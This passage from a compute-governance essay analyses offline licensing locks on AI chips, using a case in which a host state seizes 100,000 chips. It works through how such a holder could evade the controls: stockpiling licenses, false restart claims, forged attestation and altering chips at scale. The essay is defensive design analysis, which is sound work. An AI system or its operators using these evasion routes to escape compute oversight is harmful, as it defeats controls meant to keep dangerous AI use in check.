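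A meter that counts clock cycles avoids most of that problem because the same clock drives the computation, so slowing the clock slows the chip by about as much. The holder would have to separate the meter from the computation, for instance by making the chip work without the meter registering it, whereas a calendar clock is already separate.

If a calendar clock's battery dies, the chip loses the date, and a disconnected chip cannot get a trustworthy one from outside. It can treat its licenses as expired, in which case an honest owner loses them because of a flat battery, or treat them as valid, in which case a host could keep using them past their expiry by removing the battery. Only the first choice makes sense for chips that an openly hostile party might seize.

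Metering also burdens honest holders less. A chip that is busy half the time needs renewals half as often, while a calendar license runs down on idle days too.

A license can combine the two limits and end at whichever comes first. *Resourced Authority* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, describes a license with both a budget and an expiry, along with a ceiling in the hardware that no license can exceed, whoever signs it. In the running case, if the host once obtained the missing signatures by pressure or deceit, the ceiling would limit it to one license of ordinary length, after which it would need the signatures again. Adding a date to a metered license has little downside even if the clock is weak, because a holder who defeated the clock would still be limited by the meter.

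### Stopping or slowing down

When its allowance runs out, a chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. In RAND's 2024 scheme, as Ansari reports it, an unlicensed chip can fall back to 1 percent of its computing performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) allows for either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown.

At one percent of full speed, the 100,000 chips would together do roughly the work of 1,000 chips at full speed, for as long as the host kept them running. Over a year that adds up to 3.65 days of the whole site's normal output, so the host would need nearly two years to do as much work as one more weekly license would allow. That is too slow for a large training run. It might be enough to run an existing model for a limited number of users, although some models would respond too slowly at that speed to be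 useful.

How much an expired license limits the host depends on how far it slows the chip. Ma and Forzani simulated slowing an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, by restricting its access to its own memory. Making the chip's large shared cache, a store of recently used data, eight times slower to respond cut the speed at which a language model generates text by 80 percent, but barely affected the earlier stage in which the model processes the prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut prompt processing speed by up to 80 percent and left text generation almost unchanged. These restrictions take effect within 80,000 cycles and need very little extra circuitry. But with chips running at 20 percent of full speed, the host would keep the equivalent of 20,000 chips, or 73 days of full output a year. Combining restrictions slows the chip further. Slowing every kind of work to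 1 percent of full speed, including training, which they did not simulate, would probably take a blunter method, such as halting the chip for most of every second.

Ma and Forzani want gradual control because a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip, and because they expect operators will often be unsure whether an AI system is misbehaving. In the running case, the host's conduct leaves little such doubt, and the outside parties have no reason to let it keep 20 percent of its computing capacity.

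Slowdowns are easier to justify than complete halts in disputes that fall short of a seizure. Signers will hesitate to refuse a renewal if a mistake would shut down hospitals' or banks' computing. They can refuse earlier and on weaker evidence when refusal only slows the chips and lets the owner save its work. An agreement could provide for a slowdown after the first missed renewal and a complete halt some days later. Firmware could do this fairly easily, but Petrie's security blocks, as he describes them, only permit or prevent an operation.

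Intel On Demand sells customers licenses that unlock certain features of processors they already have. Both Ansari and Al Ramiah et al. cite this commercial precedent as a sign that manufacturers can build and run such a licensing system. It is not a precedent for a hostile holder, because Intel's customers have contracts and warranties to lose and can pay for the features they want, whereas the host cannot buy the two missing signatures from anyone.

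### What "offline" means

In offline licensing, as this scheme is usually called, "offline" means that the chip checks the license itself, without contacting a server. The name applies whether or not the site is connected and whether or not the signers are willing to renew. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the holder can renew a license whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise expect licensing to work at air-gapped sites, which their owners deliberately keep off all outside networks.

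The firmware design makes deliveries simple because the signers already know the chips' ID numbers and need nothing new from the site. They write 100,000 licenses of a few hundred bytes each, and a courier carries the resulting few tens of megabytes in on a memory stick. If the signers agreed, the courier could bring several months' worth in one trip. That would be convenient for an honest site but risky if the host might turn against the signers.

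In the embedded design, the courier has to carry nonces to the signers and licenses back to the chips, because the signers cannot write a license until they have the nonce. If the trip takes two days each way and signing takes one, the nonces must leave by the end of the second day of a seven-day license, and the chips must stay powered the whole time. The amount of data is still modest. A hundred million 16-byte nonces take up 1.6 gigabytes, and the returning licenses, with three signatures each, take up about 20 gigabytes.

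The outgoing nonces may worry the holder more than they worry the signers. Petrie notes that the operators of air-gapped sites might suspect that secrets are hidden in the nonces. The suspicion would have some basis, because a guard inspecting the memory stick could not tell well-encrypted data from random numbers. An operator who does not trust the chips' designers would want to inspect the circuits that generate the nonces.

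If the cable is cut, a courier can deliver license renewals instead, but a courier can't help if the issuer refuses to renew. In the running case, both happen on day 0. Only the refusal stops the chips, so they would still stop if the host repaired the cable the next morning.

The network connection matters indirectly if the signers require recent attestation reports before they renew a license. Even then, a courier could bring in the signers' challenges and take back the chips' signed replies. The location check would no longer work, because it relies on timing the reply to within milliseconds, and the parties would need an inspector in the building to replace it.

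Al Ramiah and colleagues write that renewal could be automatic in normal times, and that the signers could refuse it if, for example, a chip moved to a forbidden country. They call the result a controllable pause button, but the pause begins only when the current licenses run out. Neither of Petrie's designs lets the signers cancel a license that the chip already has. A cancellation would have to reach the chip, and the host could block it as easily as a stop command. Every license that the two outside parties signed and delivered before day 0 therefore remains valid after that day, unless the license also carries a date and the chip has a clock to enforce it.

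## How long a disconnected holder can keep computing

On day 0 the host has a fixed stock of permission to compute, and the other two parties can no longer reduce it. How much the site can compute after that depends on the number of chips, their speed, the allowance left on their meters and the number of unused licenses the host has saved.

### The size of the reserve

Let *N* be the number of chips, *A* the allowance left on each one, *k* the number of stored licenses per chip, *L* the length of a license, and *s* the number of useful operations a chip does per second. The reserve *R* is:

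*R* = *N* × (*A* + *kL*) × *s*

An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. Real jobs fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that a large training run achieves 40 percent. If the host seizes the site just after a renewal and has nothing stored, each chip has seven days left, or 604,800 seconds:

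100,000 × 604,800 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which is roughly what this site could perform in a week. Regulators have set thresholds of similar size. Under the EU's AI Act, as Ansari describes it, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

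The same calculation for longer licenses and for saved ones gives:

| What each chip has on day 0 | Days at full speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A new seven-day license | 7 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A new seven-day license, plus two days left from the last one | 9 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A new seven-day license and three more stored | 28 | 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A new 30-day license | 30 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
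| A new 30-day license and three more stored | 120 | 4.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The nine-day case is more realistic than the seven-day one, because a sensible operator renews 100,000 meters while they still have some allowance left. A host that can choose when to seize the site will do so just after a renewal.

The signers can reduce that advantage by spreading renewals over the week instead of renewing the whole site at once. With seven-day licenses and a two-day margin, the chips would then have between two and nine days left at any given moment, and 5.5 on average. The host's reserve would fall from 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with almost no burden on an honest site.

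If the meter counts clock cycles, the host can partly control *s*. Software that raised utilization from 40 to 50 percent would add a quarter to the reserve, as would switching to less precise arithmetic if it made the chips 25 percent faster. A meter that counts operations would prevent the first increase, but not necessarily the second. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a budget in operations, so that training runs above a certain scale need renewed approval. But each chip has its own meter, and a training run uses thousands of chips. To limit the whole site to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the signers would have to allow each chip no more than 10<sup>20</sup>, which it would use up in 2.9 days at 40 percent utilization.

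### Training a model and running one

Whether a week is enough to train a model depends on the model. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If that pace has held since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest runs three years later used at least 64 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, and a week at the site would provide at most 2 percent of what such a run needs. By this measure, a seven-day license looks like a strong barrier to building a new frontier model.

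The comparison is too reassuring, though, because the host may not be starting from nothing. If all three parties had approved a large training run and it was 90 percent complete on day 0, the host would need to finish only the last tenth. It could also improve a model it already had. Ansari summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can stay below regulatory thresholds by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities to it from a larger one, enlarging it after the first round of training, or spending more computing power when it answers questions. These methods would also help a host with a limited reserve, because each gets more capability out of a smaller new run.

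Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the site would produce 50 million tokens a second. This assumes that the chips reach only 10 percent of their peak speed, since generating text uses them less efficiently than training does. That output is enough for a million copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, and in a week they would write about 30 trillion tokens. These inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but the site could still run a very large number of copies.

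A week may be plenty of time for a host that already has a capable model and a short task for it, such as launching a burst of cyberattacks or analyzing a rival's stolen files. If the parties are worried about such tasks, a seven-day license does little to prevent them, and even a one-day license lets a million copies of the model run for a day.

### Running the chips in turns

Seven days on 100,000 chips is 700,000 chip-days, and metered licenses let the host choose when to use them. It could run the chips in ten groups of 10,000, one after another, for a total of 70 days. Or it could run 1,000 at a time for 700 days, nearly two years, which on the assumptions above would keep 10,000 copies of the model working throughout.

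Using the chips one group at a time does not increase the total number of operations, but it might make them more useful. Training on 100,000 chips is harder to coordinate than training on 10,000. The engineers can save the partly trained model at the end of each week and load it onto the next group. The host also gains time to prepare, correct mistakes and decide what is worth running.

A disconnected holder cannot keep computing for longer by running its chips in turns if their licenses expire on a calendar date. With a seven-day license, for example, every chip stops on the seventh day, including those never switched on, so a holder that runs a tenth of its chips at a time gets a tenth of the computing it would get by running them all.

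How much a host gains from running metered chips in turns depends on what happens to an idle chip's allowance. In Petrie's embedded design, the host would have to keep 90,000 idle chips powered for weeks, because a blackout would erase their allowances. In his firmware design, an idle chip uses up its current license if it stays on and loses the rest of that license if the host switches it off, but its stored licenses survive. A host with a new license on every chip and none in storage would therefore gain little from taking turns, whereas a host with three stored licenses per chip could keep those three indefinitely.

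### What a fallback to 1 percent leaves

If expired chips slow to 1 percent of full speed instead of stopping, the host keeps the equivalent of 1,000 chips and the reserve has no upper limit. In a year the site does another 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which alone exceeds the EU's threshold.

By the same estimate as before, 1,000 chips' worth of computing can run 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, or about 43 billion tokens a day in total. But the slowdown might affect every chip equally, in which case the site would run a million copies at half a token a second, and a 400-token answer would take more than 13 minutes. That is too slow for conversation, but the delay hardly matters for work that can wait overnight, such as searching software for flaws or sorting intercepted messages.

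The signers might still accept a fallback as a milder penalty than a complete halt, but they should see it as a small AI service that they can never withdraw. A site without a fallback could provide the same service for 700 days by running its chips in turns, so a complete halt ends that service sooner only if it is combined with a fixed end date or a power cut.

### Saving licenses before day 0

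CNAS compares operating licenses to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and software companies already give disconnected customers licenses to store locally. Nvidia, for example, lets customers run a license server inside their own data center with no connection to the company. An administrator downloads licenses from Nvidia's portal and loads them onto the server by hand. This is convenient and harmless when the customer is a paying business. In the running case, a server like that would hold the host's stockpile of licenses.

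Petrie's firmware design lets an owner store licenses because the signers can write them in advance. He wants chips to hold several licenses so that an honest owner does not have to stop work between them. He also lists stockpiling among the attacks on the design, since an owner could save licenses and keep computing after the signers stop approving new ones.

A stockpile can grow even if the signers issue only one license per chip per week, as long as some chips run less than the signers believe. Suppose the host switches off a different tenth of the site each week but still collects licenses for every chip. After a year, each chip has about five unused licenses, and the site has saved 36 days of full-speed running, or 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The host loses 36 days of output during that year, so it gains no computing overall, but it can do that work after the inspectors have left.

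Hourly attestation would make it difficult to save license time by switching chips off, because a chip must be on to respond to each challenge, and while it is on, its clock runs and uses up its license. The combination of attestation and expiring licenses therefore limits stockpiling without a separate check for it.

The embedded design's random nonces prevent the host from storing licenses for later use, but the host might instead build up allowance on the chip before going offline. Each valid license adds to a block's allowance, and Petrie's 2025 paper sets no maximum, so a chip built exactly as described could accept one license after another. The lack of a maximum may well be an omission in a short design paper rather than a deliberate choice.

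The signers know how many licenses they have issued for each block, so they would notice a request for four in one day. The host could more plausibly get extra licenses by claiming restarts. Every restart wipes out the allowance, so an honest site will sometimes need more than one license per chip per week. Petrie allows for this in his own figures, budgeting roughly 100 licenses over five years for the blocks that renew monthly, when monthly renewals alone would require 60. A host that falsely claimed one restart per chip per week could receive two licenses a week for each chip and use one. After three weeks, it would have an extra 21 days on every meter.

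These savings are more fragile than stored files, because a single power cut or maintenance restart would erase them. A year's worth is hardly plausible at a site where machines need regular servicing, but a few weeks' worth might be.

The host could stockpile licenses for any blocks on the chip that use a running count instead of a random nonce. This would not keep the chip running longer if at least one group of blocks uses random nonces and has a strict limit, because the chip stops when the first block's license runs out.

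### Renewals that depend on proof of use

Petrie (2024) proposes to address stockpiling by making the owner show that the chips have used their old licenses before the signers issue more. Each chip would add its latest license number to its attestation report. Petrie ranks this feature as medium importance, below secure boot and protected memory.

Intel's On Demand licenses are a commercial precedent for the reporting. According to Intel's documentation, the attestation service can verify two certificates from the processor, one for its state and one for its usage meter. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing the program and archived its public code in November 2025. This is stronger evidence about customers' willingness to pay to unlock hardware they have already bought than about whether a processor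 can report its own meter.

A report that gives only the license number still lets a host save some licensed time, because a chip might have started license 12 an hour ago and have nearly all of it left. If the report also includes the meter reading, the signers can renew a seven-day license only when two days or less remain, so that no chip ever has more than nine days. That would limit the site to 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whereas the host that saved licenses for a year had 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> from its saved licenses alone. The same rule exposes false claims that a chip has restarted, since the meter reads zero after a real restart.

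This assumes that the reports are true. A host that had extracted a chip's private key could sign a report that license 12 was finished when the license was still unused. Suppose the host extracted the keys of 1,000 chips and left those chips idle for a year. It would have 52 unused weekly licenses for each chip, or 364,000 chip-days in total. That is enough to run the whole site for 3.6 days, only about half as long as one weekly license for every chip would allow.

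A flaw that let the host falsify every chip's report would be much worse, because the signers would then be relying on the host's claims when they renewed licenses. They could still reject reports of impossible usage. A chip can't use much more than a week's clock cycles in a week, so if the signers never issued licenses faster than that, the host could save up at most one day of licensed computing for each day the site stood idle. A site that stood idle for a month would also draw much less electricity, unless the host wasted enough power to hide the drop. The limit on how fast licenses are issued is harder to apply to designs in which restarts destroy the allowance, because honest sites sometimes exceed it.

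Petrie's 2025 paper suggests, as future work, that the security blocks could jointly keep a log in which each block attests to the operations it allowed. This might make reports harder to falsify, because a forger would need to corrupt thousands of blocks on each chip to produce a consistent false log. The paper doesn't include a design.

### A limit on the meter

The signers would not need to trust any report if the chip limited how much allowance it could hold. Before accepting a license, each block would add the license's allowance to its current one and reject the license if the total exceeded a maximum fixed in its wiring. This would be a tiny addition to a circuit that already checks signatures. A host that could defeat the limit could presumably also defeat the license check, and would then have no reason to save licenses.

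With random nonces and a limit on the meter, *k* is zero and *A* has a known maximum, whatever the host reports or claims about restarts. This looks like the best remedy for stockpiling, and the 2025 design would need only one more rule to include it. However, it works only for chips that demand a fresh nonce. In the firmware design, the stockpile consists of files on an ordinary disk, so a limit on the chip's meter doesn't affect it.

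For stored files, the equivalent is a last activation date, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing with a real-time clock. If weekly licenses had to start within ten days of issue, a host could hold no more than one or two at a time. This protection depends entirely on the clock, and commercial experience suggests that clocks also cause trouble for honest users. Nvidia's notes on its virtual GPU software describe machines that cannot get a license because their clock differs from the license server's by more than ten minutes, often because one of the two failed to adjust for daylight saving time. A chip license could tolerate an error of hours, which would prevent most such failures and add only hours to the reserve.

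### How long a license should last

Each extra day on a license lets the host perform another 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after day 0, so the signers prefer short licenses. The argument for longer licenses is that connections fail. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice open, noting that smaller limits require more frequent renewals, which have advantages and drawbacks.

The main drawback of one-day licenses is the outages they cause. If each license arrives an hour before the old one ends, a cable fault that takes two days to repair stops all 100,000 chips for nearly two days. The extra signing is manageable even in the embedded design, where daily renewal would require about 1,160 signatures a second from each party, which a few servers could handle.

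The chips stop receiving licenses in both an accidental outage and a seizure, and they have no way to detect which has happened. An allowance that keeps an honest site running through a five-day outage therefore also lets a hostile host compute for the first five days after a seizure. Better cryptography will not change this. The parties have to decide how long an outage an honest site should survive, and accept that a hostile host can keep computing for at least that long.

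If a courier needs five days to carry nonces out and licenses back, the site should always have at least five days of allowance, but the license issuer can avoid giving it much more. With seven-day licenses that arrive when five days remain, the allowance varies between five and twelve days. With one-day licenses added every day, it stays between five and six. Both sites survive the same outage, but the host's largest possible reserve is 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the first and 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the second. Frequent small licenses on top of a steady buffer are therefore better than occasional large ones, provided that the chips limit the stored allowance to six days. Without that limit, a host could build a stockpile by adding licenses faster than it uses them.

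Commercial licensing involves a milder version of this choice. In Nvidia's virtual GPU software, a virtual machine that shuts down abruptly can leave its license unavailable for seven days, and customers whose machines often shut down this way may run out of licenses. Nvidia (2025) advises them to shorten the period for which each machine borrows a license. The company can let customers set this period because it doesn't have to plan for a customer seizing the building.

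On existing chips, the signers may be unable to issue short licenses, because in the firmware design the number of spare fuses, or write-once bits, sets a minimum length. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each license has to last about 18 days, which gives the host up to 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 300 bits, a license could be as short as six days. With ten, it would have to last half a year, and the host could do 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before any chip stopped.

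If AI accelerators stay in use for around three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, the same 100 bits would allow 11-day licenses. Restarts make longer licenses necessary, because each one wastes the rest of a license. If every chip restarts once a month for five years, an 18-day license is too short, because each chip would need two licenses a month, or 120 over the period, and it has only 100 bits. The license has to last the whole month, which raises the host's possible reserve to about 10<sup>26</sup> operations before it has saved anything.

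Petrie's alternative, in which chips request approval after each restart, burns no bits, so the signers could choose any license length. That flexibility may justify the extra dependence on the signers at a site shared by three rival parties.

Even the best of these arrangements, daily top-ups with a six-day limit, allows the host twice the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Keeping the site under that threshold would require a limit of 2.9 days. A five-day courier would be too slow to keep an honest site running under that limit, so the parties would need a satellite link or a second cable that they trusted to be restored within three days.

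## How well the license check holds against someone who has the chips

The host will eventually use up its reserve and need either the two missing signatures or a way to run the chips without them. It cannot feasibly forge the signatures, and it would have to break into places it does not control to steal the other parties' signing keys. But the license check is inside chips that the host can open, measure and destroy.

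### What the seizure changes

Once the host has seized the chips, it no longer has to limit its experiments to keep them secret. It can have its whole engineering staff work around the clock and leave opened chips lying on the bench. It can also accept losing chips, since destroying 1,000 of them would use up only 1 percent of the site's supply. Each failed attempt destroys one chip, and the engineers learn something they can use in the next attempt.

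According to the summary of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, tamper-evident casings, secure boot and cryptography all have limits against someone with unlimited time to analyze and alter the hardware. An enclosure that disables the chip when opened would make each attempt more expensive, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that such chips are one to five years away. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

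The host may have studied the chips before day 0. If the manufacturer sells the same model elsewhere, the host could have bought a few hundred and spent years examining them in a laboratory that the agreement doesn't cover. Attestation at the shared site would not detect this.

### Flaws in every chip and work on each chip

All 100,000 chips run the same firmware, so if the host finds a flaw that lets it skip the license check on one chip, the same method should work on the rest. The host can probably apply it to them over the site's own network within hours.

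A flaw in the circuits is just as widely shared, and often no update can correct it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, flawed security features could require replacing millions of expensive chips. If the outside parties learned of such a flaw before day 0, they could either pay for 100,000 new chips or leave the old ones in place without the license's protection.

Physical alteration is different because changing one chip leaves the other 99,999 unchanged. According to Petrie and Aarne, how fast a state could alter the chips would depend on how often an alteration succeeds, how much suitable equipment the state has, and how much time and money each alteration takes.

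Many weaknesses would fall between those that defeat the check on every chip at once and those that take new research for each chip. The host might discover a flaw that all the chips share but still need a technician to spend 15 minutes on each board to exploit it. The host would then do the research once, and only the labor would grow with the number of chips.

### How long unlocking the site would take

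Let *P* be the preparation time, in which the engineers find a method and make it reliable. Let *N* be the number of chips, *h* the hours of work on each, and *w* the number of workstations. The time until the last chip is free of its license check is:

*T* = *P* + *N* × *h* ÷ *w*

Suppose each chip takes eight hours and the host has 50 workstations running day and night:

100,000 × 8 ÷ 50 = 16,000 hours, or about 22 months

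Preparation adds to that time. With a single eight-hour shift a day, the same work would take five and a half years. If the host can exploit a firmware flaw over the network, *h* is close to zero and *T* is hardly longer than *P*.

The inputs are invented, since nobody has published real ones, so the range matters more than any single result:

| Work on each chip | Workstations | First 10,000 chips | All 100,000 chips |
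|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 8 hours | 50 | 67 days | 22 months |
| 8 hours | 500 | 1 week | 67 days |
| 1 week | 50 | 3.8 years | 38 years |
| 1 week | 500 | 4.6 months | 3.8 years |

A state could presumably afford 500 workstations. It could easily add more if a technician can do the work with ordinary electronics tools, but if the work requires the instruments that chip companies use to diagnose faulty circuits, the supply of those instruments and of trained operators may limit how many workstations it can run.

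Judging the protection by the date when the last chip is unlocked also overstates it, because the host can use each chip as soon as it is unlocked. At eight hours per chip, 50 workstations can unlock 150 chips a day. Petrie and Aarne mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in 56 days, and that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. After two weeks, the host would have as many working chips as DeepSeek used, and after three and a half months, as many as Meta used.

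Failed alterations slow this down. If half of the attempts ruin the chip, the host gets 75 working chips a day instead of 150, and never more than 50,000 in total. Chips that survive may also be less reliable. Even with undamaged hardware, Meta's training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. If altered chips failed ten times as often, a run of that size would stop about three times an hour. Failures would disrupt a finished model running on small groups of chips much less, because each failure would interrupt only one group.

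### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design uses thousands of security blocks to try to make *h* very large. In most of computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this, because any one block can stop the chip and the holder has to get past all of them without breaking anything.

If each chip had 10,000 blocks, the host would have to alter every one successfully. At one minute per block, that would take 167 hours per chip, or about a week. The eight hours in the earlier example would allow less than three seconds per block, so that example fits a chip with only a few places to alter.

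The chance of success falls quickly too. Suppose the host defeats each block with probability 0.999, each failure ruins the chip, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of defeating all 10,000 is:

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00005

On those assumptions, the host would have about five working chips out of 100,000. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so five would be an excellent result for the outside parties.

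But the result depends heavily on the 0.999, which is illustrative and does not come from Petrie. If the host succeeded 99.99 percent of the time, 37 percent of the chips would survive. If it succeeded 99.999 percent of the time, 90 percent would. The result depends just as much on the number of blocks. With 1,000 blocks instead of 10,000, a host that succeeded 99.9 percent of the time would keep 37 percent of the chips.

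The calculation also assumes that the host cannot try again after a failure. If nine failures in ten left the block and its surroundings intact, the host could repeat those attempts and would lose the chip on only about one block in 10,000. That alone would raise the share of surviving chips from 0.005 percent to 37 percent. Petrie's plan to put the license circuitry directly beside the circuitry it controls is therefore important, because it makes a careless alteration likely to damage something the chip needs. He adds that leading AI chips have features smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

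Petrie writes in one passage that the holder must defeat "every single" block, and in another, the majority. The difference matters because a holder who defeats each block 99.9 percent of the time still leaves about ten blocks per chip undefeated on average. If the chip could work around as many as 20 dead blocks, more than 99 percent of the altered chips would be usable. Manufacturers already sell large chips with a few faulty sections switched off, so some tolerance for dead blocks is plausible. Petrie would have auditors examine the layout to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several blocks. The audit would also have to establish that the chip cannot do useful work with a handful of its sections missing.

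Redundancy also creates a risk for honest holders, because a single faulty block can stop a chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip and a one-in-a-million chance that a given block fails in a year, about 1 percent of the chips would wrongly stop each year, or 1,000 at the site in the running case. Petrie notes that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects the methods that keep other parts of a chip reliable to control the risk.

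### A flaw that all the blocks share

The multiplication above is valid only if defeating one block makes the host no more likely to defeat the others. Random slips during physical work may be roughly independent, but design errors are not. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of the same circuit and that circuit accepts an invalid license under some condition, every block on every chip accepts it. The probability that all of them fail is then the probability that the host finds the error, however many blocks the chip has.

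Petrie responds by proposing several kinds of block in each chip. Besides the variants that use secret keys or no cryptography, he suggests making several physical layouts of the same design and using different signature algorithms. An error in one algorithm would compromise only the blocks that use it, and the others would still stop the chip.

Petrie estimates that half of the secret bits in the block without cryptography would be public after five years, and that a holder would still need about 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, guesses to forge a license. If the circuit allows one guess a second, forging a license that lasts a month would take about a year. Neither a quantum computer nor a mathematical advance in breaking signatures would shorten the search.

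Using several designs helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose the host has a 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one design within a year. With four independent designs, the chance that it finds a flaw in all four is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8 percent. If it finds flaws in only three and each design has 2,500 blocks, the blocks of the fourth design still take 42 hours per chip at a minute each. With 50 workstations, the whole site would take nine and a half years.

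But four designs on one chip may have been written by the same engineers, and they share a power supply and the software that turned them into circuits. The blocks that burn a fuse-like element for each license also depend on a voltage source outside the block, which Petrie concedes may be vulnerable. If the host has a 10 percent chance of finding a weakness in something all four designs share, its overall chance of success is about 11 percent, and a fifth design would barely change that. The designers would then do better to look for shared parts than to add more variants.

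A shared flaw can also be deliberate. The three parties in the running case would all want a hand in designing the chips, because none would trust a lock that the others had built alone. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state involved in design and manufacturing could introduce subtle weaknesses that are very hard to rule out. If the host did this, it would have finished its preparation by day 0. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. If the weakness is in every chip, a sample of one could be enough, but the inspectors would have to recognize a weakness designed to look like ordinary engineering.

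### Three tiers of adversary

Whether these defenses are good enough depends on who attacks them. Ansari objects to calling hardware simply "tamper-proof" and divides adversaries into three tiers.

Commercial actors who want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for weak points in firmware and license logic, or disguise their workloads. Ansari thinks current techniques such as secure boot can in principle deal with them. Well-resourced groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips, using equipment they can buy. Nation-states have semiconductor laboratories where specialists can edit circuits, probe them directly or reconstruct a chip's whole design.

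Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks are large enough to resist the middle tier. The 40,000-transistor budget "appears tight" once designers add circuits to detect interference and to hide secrets from someone who measures the chip's power use or emissions. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes space, power and design effort.

Petrie's own figures support the doubt. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the random number generator, the meter, the function the block controls and all protection against interference. But part of Ansari's list does not apply to the main type of block, which holds only public keys and therefore no secrets. The chip also has room for larger blocks. If each grew to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would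 still take up only 1.5 percent of an H100. Designing and testing the extra protection may be harder than finding space for it.

Ansari's standard for the first two tiers is that circumvention should cost more than compliance. For states, it is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find, as with the seals and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material. Evidence does not restrain the host after day 0, which leaves Ansari's further claim that physical attacks do not scale, because altering or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors.

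### What supports the claim that physical attacks do not scale

Ansari gives no hours, costs or success rates for this claim, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. Specialists do this kind of work on single chips, slowly and with expensive instruments, and a chip with thousands of blocks would multiply the effort. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious about the best protective enclosures, and consider it difficult to estimate what defeating each additional device would cost a state.

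Altering chips is slow today, but that is weak evidence that it would stay slow at scale, because hardly anyone has had a reason to alter 100,000 identical chips. The first chip might take a team several months and the thousandth a few hours, once the team had settled on the sequence of steps and automated some of them. Factories are good at this kind of work, since every chip is the same model and needs the same steps.

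Whether altering the chips is "economically implausible" also depends on the price of replacing them. Suppose a replacement chip costs $30,000 and an hour at a workstation, including staff, costs $500. Altering a chip is then cheaper than buying one if it takes less than 60 hours and usually succeeds. Eight hours would cost $4,000, and a week of continuous work $84,000. But the host may be unable to buy replacements at any price, because the other parties would surely try to cut off its supply. It might then be willing to spend several times the market price on each working chip, which would make alteration worthwhile even if it took well over 60 hours.

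Only a test on real hardware could supply *h*, and this literature describes no license lock for an AI chip that has been built and independently tested. Hassan Mujtaba, writing for the hardware news site Wccftech, quotes Nvidia's statement that no feature in its chips lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely. Sharma, in *'Kill switch'*, likewise finds no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled deployed chips over an export violation. An expiring license is not a remote command, but if manufacturers had made serious use of either, there would be some experience of how customers attacked it.

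Ansari quotes RAND's conclusion that the H100's existing security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, and that more research is needed before such mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession. Petrie and Aarne recommend follow-up work that includes attacks by friendly testers. For the running case, a useful test would be to give several hundred finished chips to independent laboratories, let them destroy as many as they liked, and record the preparation time, the hours spent per chip and the share of chips that still worked. If every laboratory failed to defeat the license check, that would be encouraging, but it would not prove that a state with more people and more time would also fail.

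### How long commercial locks have lasted

Companies have sold locked hardware to millions of customers who wanted it unlocked, and those cases give some idea of *P*. In February 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. The limit roughly halved the cards' mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

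TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* recounts that Nvidia undid the first version itself by releasing driver software without the limit. By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had software that restored 70 percent of mining performance on later cards, and it eventually restored full performance on most models. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a full bypass took a year. *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reported on May 19, 2022, about 15 months after the first card with the limit, that all three versions had partly or completely failed. Because anyone could download the bypass software, *h* was practically zero.

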